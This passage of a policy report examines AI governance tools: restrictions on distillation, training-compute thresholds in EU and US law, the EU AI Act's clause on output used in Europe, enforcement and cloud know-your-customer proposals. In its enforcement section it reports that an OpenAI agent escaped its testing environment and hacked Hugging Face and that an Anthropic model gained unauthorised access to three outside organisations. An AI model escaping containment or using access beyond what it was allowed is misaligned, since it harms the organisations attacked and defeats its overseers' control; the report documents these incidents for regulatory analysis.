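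This argument depends on the provider reading its traffic, or at least the patterns in it. Otherwise, a country rule would stop honest customers, but organised ones could easily find a reseller. If the provider does monitor traffic, much of the work of catching distillers could continue without the country rule, since Anthropic's terms already forbid customers anywhere from extracting Claude's abilities to train a competing model. The country rule would still prevent large open contracts, make it easier to justify closing accounts, and cause some delay.

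Delaying one Chinese model by a few months is worth more to someone who thinks a short American lead is very important than to someone who mainly fears criminals, since criminals can already download a capable model. The delay is also worth less if only some providers restrict access. Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that restrictions stop a determined buyer only about as well as those of the least guarded company with a model worth copying.

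## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

European and American laws classify AI models by the total number of operations used to train them, counted in FLOP. Lawmakers treat a very large total as a sign that a model may be able to do serious harm, whatever its developer plans to do with it. The TPP limit on rented chips is based on chip performance instead.

### What each threshold triggers

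The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose" models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*), and the Act let the Commission start fining providers a year later.

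The provider calculates its model's training compute itself. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as use by at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU.

The American rules set their main threshold ten times higher.

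| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | The provider documents the model | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | The provider notifies the Commission and manages the risks | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | The developer tells the federal government about its training runs, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
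| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | The exporter needs a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad | BIS never enforced it and removed the control in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes a report on the model and tells the state about serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

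California divides developers above its threshold of 10^26 FLOP by revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that the heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. A smaller developer need only publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

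New York's law now has nearly the same design as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rewrite replaced a definition of large developers based on computation with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

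Neither state asks developers to report how much compute they used. California requires them to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the FLOP used to train it. A developer therefore decides for itself whether the law applies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU also relies on self-reported figures, as did the revoked federal order, with no independent technical check in either. If a developer trains in its own data centre, there are also no cloud billing records to check the figures against.

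### How developers estimate the figure

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its training data, a model multiplies by each of its parameters once and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

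For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and below the American ones. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

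The other method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. For V3's 2.79 million H800 chip-hours, at 40% of peak speed, it gives about 4 × 10^24 operations, close to the first answer. The Commission's guidelines accept either method if the provider thinks its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

Distillation produces much smaller totals. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens that a stronger model wrote:

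6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The result is above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about 1/24 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/240 of the American ones. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate training data. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated the trillion tokens at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^24, an eighth of the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that had collected the answers through another company's API, as in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed, would not know the size of the model that generated them and so could not calculate this total.

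A company that modifies somebody else's model usually escapes the duties too. Under the guidelines, it becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the original poses systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is as much computation as went into V3. A company modifying a model known to have taken 10^26 FLOP can therefore use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before the duties apply, ten times what it could use if the original developer had kept the figure secret.

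### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The main practical advantage of using training compute as a first screen, as Heim and Koessler proposed, is that developers know roughly how much a model will need before training starts, because they have to book chips months ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. A law that relied on either could not require a developer to protect a model's weights during training. SB 53 covers a developer from the moment it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP.

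High thresholds also exempt most people. An Nvidia B200 running at 40% of its peak does about 3.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes some 31 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs about $93 million, so no one would reach this threshold by accident. But 10^25 FLOP costs about $9 million, which many start-ups could pay. On the A100, Nvidia's leading chip when the EU was drafting the Act, the same run would have taken seven times as many chip-hours.

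As chips improve and budgets grow, each fixed threshold covers more models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, estimates that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If they are right, the American threshold will by then cover more models than the European one did in 2025.

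The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, as the United States repeatedly did with its supercomputer limits. Ansari cites a proposal to move the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, but in September 2026 it was still 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, but the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

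### Whether training compute tracks ability

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, set out the main case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between computation and risk is unstable because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation, and because some gains in ability come after training.

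Hooker's argument is compatible with Heim and Koessler's point that a smaller training run gives a weaker model, because they compare runs at a single moment and Hooker looks at change over time. A developer choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP today will nearly always get a better model from the larger run, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today may still beat one trained with 10^26 two years ago.

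The dispute therefore depends partly on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of January 2025 with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by January 2027, an eighth of the American threshold but still above the European one.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, suggests a faster pace for small models. Puri, a researcher at RAND, an American research institute, collected the scores of more than 5,000 downloadable models on six standard tests. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri compared model size, not training compute, and concedes that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, so real progress was probably slower than the scores imply.

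Over time, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models because computation gets cheaper. It also misses models that would have counted as dangerous when legislators chose the number. Raising the threshold corrects the first problem but worsens the second.

Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute leaves out how widely people use a model and what for. They recommend against using it alone, and say that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied first filter. Heim and Koessler had proposed something similar. The remaining disagreement is about what happens to a capable model under the threshold, which the filter would not flag for review. The EU has a way to designate such a model, but SB 53 doesn't, although lawmakers acknowledge in its preamble that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

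### Training after pretraining, and computation at the time of use

When lawmakers drafted the first thresholds, developers spent most of their computation on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also spend much of it on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula doesn't estimate the computation for this stage well, because the model may write many attempts for each one it learns from.

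A law can easily require developers to count the compute used for training after the initial run, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total. But a small amount of this further training can make a model much more capable. DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, by training V3 further. It later reported that this took about 147,000 H800 chip-hours, roughly 5% of V3's final run, so V3 and R1 together stayed well below the EU threshold. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning.

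The proposed treaty deals with this by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, R1's extra training used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have exceeded the limit. The true number may be lower, since chips run less efficiently when a model is writing out attempts. A limit this low can block the training that turned V3 into R1, but it would also block much routine work on large models.

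Developers can also make a model more capable without further training, for example by having it write out longer reasoning, or try a problem a hundred times and pick the best attempt. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU and US thresholds attach no duty to this computation. Ansari suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a single-pass model might require only 10^24 if the model does enough computation at the time of use.

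The gap matters more for some harms than others. If a 70-billion-parameter model makes 100 attempts at a question and writes 10,000 tokens for each, it needs 1.4 × 10^17 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. A B200 could do this in under three minutes at 40% of its peak speed, though generating text usually runs slower than that. Someone with one hard question about a pathogen can easily afford it. A company answering millions of people would pay 100 times as much for every answer, so it still has a strong reason to put the computation into training, where it counts toward a threshold.

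### Harmful campaigns and ordinary business work

If small models can do harm, lawmakers might think of lowering the threshold to reach them. Puri's study tests what that would involve. It starts from four kinds of harm and takes the scale of each from a real case:

- In 2015 fraudsters impersonated employees of the American network company Ubiquiti and cost it more than $46 million. The simulated version sends about ten e-mails to each of 1,000 employees.
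- About 13,000 automated accounts posted some 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
- The DeepNude app made fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people. The simulation makes about 100,000 images in one to three months.
- A fraudster phones a victim in a cloned voice, and a language model answers in real time.

Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017 that American rules do not control, and measured how much computation and memory traffic each task took. Puri then simulated thousands of runs, varying the length of the messages, the size of the model and the time available, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulations left out. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for the upper estimate of every campaign.

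Puri also reports that each of five ordinary jobs took more computation than any of the campaigns. That claim looks too strong. The table compares the study's figures for the five jobs with an estimate for the Brexit campaign, calculated by multiplying the study's own ranges for posts, tokens and model size by two operations per parameter.

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls for a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
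| Screening a day's e-mail for phishing at a 1,000-person organisation | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| **Writing the posts for a Brexit-sized campaign** | **10^16 to 6 × 10^17** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training one recommendation system | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The two smallest jobs fall below the campaign. Puri's figure for e-mail screening assumes 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 e-mails of 100 tokens each would produce 10 million. Using that total would raise the job to the bottom of the campaign's range.

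The policy conclusion still holds after the correction, because it requires only that harmful and ordinary uses overlap in how much computation they need. Any limit on computation low enough to stop the campaign would also stop a car from recognising pedestrians for an afternoon. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 10 million times the computation the campaign used.

These figures are for running models, whereas the laws count the compute used to train them. Lowering a training threshold far enough to cover the models in the study would be almost as indiscriminate. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the proposed treaty, which is far stricter than any existing law, would monitor only training runs of at least 10^22 FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach in about a week. University laboratories and small companies do runs of that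 size. The small models that fraudsters would use are already on thousands of hard drives.

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that none of these laws was written to stop spam. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ubiquiti's loss was about a twentieth of that dollar amount. Puri also suggests, more worryingly, that someone might design a deadly pathogen with very little computation, but the study doesn't measure that. It also leaves open whether models below 30 billion parameters are good enough to run the campaigns, though Puri cites experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote more persuasive political messages than people did.

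### Thresholds that combine computation with something else

Some rules vary the figure according to a second fact. The Treasury's rules on American investment in Chinese AI, which Benchmark's lawyers had to consider in the Manus case, set several thresholds:

- An American may not invest in a company developing a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train.
- The limit drops to 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.
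- Above 10^23, the investor has to notify the Treasury.
- For some uses there is no minimum. The rules ban investment at any size if the company intends the system for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and they require notice if it intends the system for purposes such as controlling robots or testing computer defences.

The lower threshold for biology addresses an objection from Bommasani and colleagues that models for different kinds of data take very different amounts of computation. Evo 2, an American DNA model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a general threshold of 10^25 but above the biological one. The revoked executive order set an even lower biological threshold of 10^23. But the type of data is a proxy too. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans and other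 complex organisms to make the model less useful for weapons, and including them would have barely changed the amount of computation.

The clauses on intended use are meant to regulate directly the uses that the compute threshold stands in for. The investor has to make reasonable inquiries, but mostly learns what the company is willing to disclose. A military contractor that describes its product as a logistics assistant would still face the compute test, which applies whatever the stated purpose. But that test relies on the company to report its computation honestly, since an investor can rarely audit a training run.

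The first version of New York's bill was meant to close the distillation gap by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million (law firm Willkie, 2025). The amended law has no such clause. At $3 per B200-hour, the 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP in the earlier example would cost around $400,000, so even the original clause would not have covered that model unless generating the data had cost millions of dollars more.

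A threshold can also change without an amendment. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Diffusion Rule's control on weights exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP, since there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. Kumar and Manning examined another moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. However, a developer could not be sure beforehand whether a rival's unannounced run had raised the threshold above its own model, and the main reason for counting computation was to give advance notice.

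Even people who want much stronger limits agree little on where to set the thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which give numbers. Their thresholds for banning a training run outright range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### Thresholds on developers

Lawmakers can also base the threshold on the company, for example on its revenue. Revenue is easy to check against audited accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance. But Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company measures such as staff numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees compared with the businesses such tests usually target, while a car maker experimenting with AI would count as large. DeepSeek, a small organisation, had built an influential model.

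SB 53 avoids part of this problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have crossed 10^26 FLOP, which excludes the car maker. But it still exempts a company with a lot of money and no sales from some requirements. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If it trained a model above the threshold, it would have to report serious incidents but would not need to publish a plan for preventing them.

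In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different company test, in which regulation would depend on how much a developer spends on AI research and development. They argue that the risks come from a company's activities as a whole, including its unreleased models and trade secrets, and that counting computation for each model becomes less meaningful as developers spread it across many stages. A spending test also avoids some of the accounting described above, because it treats money spent on pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments the same way.

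A test of this kind would cover a leading laboratory even if it switched to small training runs. It would not cover a team that spends a few hundred thousand dollars distilling one of that laboratory's models, or a company that downloads a strong model and modifies it. New York and California also leave out most companies that modify downloaded models. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

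## The EU rule on AI output used in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to pick out the riskiest models, but one clause depends on where a system's output is used. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to companies outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The locations of the company's chips, head office and owners don't matter. In principle the rule catches exactly the cases it is meant for, but enforcing it requires finding out where the output was used.

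### What the clause covers

The Act mainly regulates providers, which develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their work. Article 2 covers providers that sell in the Union, wherever they are based, and deployers located there. Under Article 2(1)(c), it also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if their system's output is used there.

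According to Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the rule is meant to stop companies getting round the law and to protect people in the Union. The recital gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign one to do a job with an AI system the Act would treat as high-risk. The foreign company could process data from Europe and send back the results without selling or running the system there.

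The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that someone uses it there. Suppose a software vendor in Texas forbids its customers to do European work, and one of them does it anyway. The Act would cover the vendor under the article's wording but not under the recital's. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but not to override its articles.

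The Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and it defines both as acts that happen in the Union. On a literal reading, a vendor that has never supplied anyone in the Union is not a provider, so the part of the clause that covers providers would apply to almost nobody. A court would probably avoid that reading.

The clause also covers only AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, apply only if someone places the model on the EU market.

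### Job applications scored in Manila

Suppose a retailer in Lyon receives 5,000 applications for 50 jobs. It sends them to a contractor in Manila, which runs them through the Texan vendor's scoring program and returns a spreadsheet of the best 200. A recruiter in Lyon reads the list and decides whom to interview.

Software that filters job applications is high-risk under the Act, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's view is that human involvement does not affect the classification. The vendor would have to manage the system's risks, document the system and assess for itself whether it meets the requirements. The contractor, as the deployer, would have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it.

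The retailer's position is less clear. The Act makes importers responsible for foreign AI systems they bring to the Union market, but the retailer bought only a list of scores. It would be a deployer if the contractor ran the program under the retailer's authority, but a careful lawyer could draft the contract to make that hard to show.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment left Article 2(1) unchanged.

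The Act's prohibitions already apply, including to foreign companies under the same clause. If the Manila contractor used AI to infer applicants' emotions from recorded interviews, it would break the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission interprets as covering job applicants.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, and it consulted on them until 23 June, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act does not define "used", so it is open to argument whether a recruiter who reads an AI system's score and ignores it has used it.

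### How a regulator could find out

Nothing in the spreadsheet shows that software produced it. Since August 2026 the Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but a column of scores has no such mark.

The best evidence would come from privacy law. The retailer has to tell applicants that it sends their data outside the EU, and normally has to keep a record of such transfers. Applicants can also ask who received their data, and the retailer usually has a month to answer. These records would show that the applications went to Manila, but not whether a program or clerks scored them there. To find that out, an inspector would need the contract and invoices in Lyon, an employee willing to talk, or the contractor's logs in the Philippines.

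Complaints could also help. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, has opened online tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, anyone may complain, but only about systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems from a company that also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms.

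A complaint about the Manila contractor would therefore go to a national authority. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing summarised by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Representatives, turnover and fines

A regulator that learns where the output went still needs someone to hold responsible. For this, the Act again relies on facts that are easier to check. A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative before it makes a high-risk system available on the Union market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) describes the representative as a person or company in the Union with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. The representative keeps the provider's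 documents and deals with the authorities.

This duty depends on offering a product on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether it applies to a Texan vendor that has never done so. The Manila contractor needs no representative, because the duty does not apply to deployers. The companies that Article 2(1)(c) brings under the Act are therefore the least likely to have anyone in Europe whom a regulator can contact.

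The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The same figures apply to breaches of the high-risk duties, except that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower amount. Worldwide turnover, which comes from company accounts, doesn't measure how much output reached Europe. But if the fine were a percentage of European sales, a vendor with no European sales would owe nothing.

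The fine can deter a large company far more than a small one with the same compliance costs. In a hypothetical case, the Manila contractor has a turnover of €4 million, so its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €120,000. If following the Act costs it €30,000 a year and it cares only about money, it will comply only if it thinks the yearly chance of a maximum fine is above 25% (30,000 / 120,000). A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million, so with the same compliance costs it would comply if it thought the chance was above 0.05%.

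Collecting fines abroad is even harder. EU privacy law also applies to some companies outside the EU, and its enforcement against Clearview AI is a useful precedent. Clearview is an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total, including €5.2 million in France for ignoring an earlier order. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU.

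### What the Commission has enforced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm sells representative services, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have appointed a representative by then. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests are a step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

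In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) relays a Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The Euronews report also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

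Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission believes the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pretraining run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus and described the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

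Article 2(1)(c) does not clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's server in the Union. It applies when someone uses a system's output in the Union, and the company is not using the agent's output in any ordinary sense. A clause about harm suffered in the Union would fit such cases better.

Regulators find it hard to establish even where harm occurred without the companies' help. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

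The Commission had an easier task when the output was public. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok, X's AI tool. The images had appeared on X, where officials could see them. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

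### How companies keep features out of Europe

Like regulators, companies that want to stay outside European law often cannot see where people use their products. They have therefore used proxies too, as American developers did when they refused customers by region.

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", ITPro reported in *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the right to use such models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This does not apply to end users of products that incorporate the models.

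Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* works out the consequences. A company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and distribute it in Europe, and may have staff in its European office do the work. An employee who lives in the EU may use the models for a non-EU employer, but not for a private project. For a photo-captioning app, the licence and the Act differ as follows:

| Company | Where people use the app | May it build on the model? | Does the AI Act cover it? |
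|---|---|---|---|
| In Boston | Berlin | Yes | Yes |
| In Boston | Boston only | Yes | No |
| In Berlin | Boston only | No | Yes, if it runs the system itself |

Meta's test depends on the developer's address, which a licence can state simply and a court can check. The test does not keep the models' output out of Europe, since millions of Europeans could use the Boston company's app. It also does not limit who can obtain the file. Durner recorded in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed downloads of the Llama 3.2 multimodal models in the EU, but anyone outside the EU could pass on a copy.

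The wording of such an exclusion can also move legal duties from the developer to its customer. Normally, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the developer counts as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly excluded that use, the customer becomes the provider instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary of the Commission's 2025 guidelines. On this reading, Meta would keep the provider's duties, because its terms allow non-EU companies to sell such products in Europe. A blanket ban on European products would have moved those duties to the Boston company, which would have had to document a model it did not train.

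In September 2025 Apple released a feature that translates conversations through its AirPods earphones, but withheld it only from people who were in the EU and also had an Apple account registered there. An American tourist could use it in Paris, and a Parisian could use it in New York. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought the feature to the EU that December.

These cases are weak evidence about Article 2(1)(c), because Apple was objecting to a different law and Meta's decision is usually attributed to privacy rules. They do show that a company unsure of its duties under European law will sometimes restrict access broadly across Europe, shutting out harmless users.

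### Would work move offshore without the clause?

Without Article 2(1)(c), the Lyon retailer could avoid the high-risk rules by e-mailing a file to Manila. That costs almost nothing, so a rule based on where the software runs would be as easy to satisfy as the school's book count in Hardt and colleagues' example. The output clause prevents this because the retailer could avoid it only by no longer using the scores, which are the reason it hired the contractor.

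The clause does not make the scores harder to hide, though. A contractor that spends €30,000 a year on compliance has to charge more than a rival that ignores the Act, and a retailer comparing prices may choose the rival. The rule would then take business from the compliant contractor without stopping its rival. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and others call on EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check what AI developers declare about their own models.

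Nobody can yet measure how much work would move or how many contractors would cheat, because the hiring rules do not start until December 2027. The objection is strongest for small foreign companies with no property in Europe. A large vendor with European customers has contracts to lose and assets a court can seize, and an employee might reveal violations.

Authorities can also enforce the clause long after the AI was used. If a rejected applicant sues the retailer for discrimination, the court may order the retailer to hand over its correspondence with the contractor in Manila. That would reveal the scoring, and the authorities could then act against the contractor and perhaps the vendor. Punishing some offenders late achieves less than the prevention that export licences aim for, but it gives a company with a reputation to protect a reason to comply from the start.

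Lawmakers could make the clause easier to enforce by requiring European buyers of AI-generated scores for high-risk purposes to obtain the vendor's documents before buying and to keep them. An inspector in Lyon could then check for the file without going to Manila or seeing the software run. A retailer could still claim that people had done the scoring, but it would have to do so in writing, and an implausibly low price per application would cast doubt on the claim.

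## Proposals to make use visible

If regulators could see what a cluster of chips was doing, they would have less need to ask where the chips were or who owned the customer. Some proposals would make cloud companies find out who rents their chips and why. Others would use electricity use and data traffic to identify the type of work, or rely on reports from foreign inspectors or from the chips themselves.

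### Customer checks for cloud companies

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The proposal (reproduced in Justia, 2024) drew on a 2021 executive order against cyberattacks launched from rented American servers and on the 2023 order on AI. BIS had published an earlier outline for comment in September 2021.

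The proposal would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to keep a written programme for identifying foreign customers, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The minimum record would have included a customer's name, address, e-mail addresses, and means and source of payment, according to Ankura's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule*. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but only if the providers had "knowledge" of the training, so a provider that could not tell what a customer was doing would have had little to report.

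In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. President Trump instead revoked the 2023 order and kept the 2021 one, which he had signed. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still described the proposal as not enacted, and no final rule has followed. The remote-access rule of November 2026 calls for checks on customers' ownership, but it covers far fewer rentals than the proposal would have.

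A narrower scheme came from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The Commerce proposal would have covered a foreigner renting one small server for a website. Egan and Heim would check only customers who use about as much computation as it took to train the strongest models of the day, such as GPT-4. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

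1. The provider multiplies the chip-hours it bills by the speed of the chips, which gives a running total of operations for each customer.
2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider checks its incorporation, directors and main owners against government registers.
3. The customer explains in outline what it wants the computation for.
4. The provider watches for a mismatch, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but whose usage looks like training.
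5. The provider reports customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to the government, which can tell it to refuse them.

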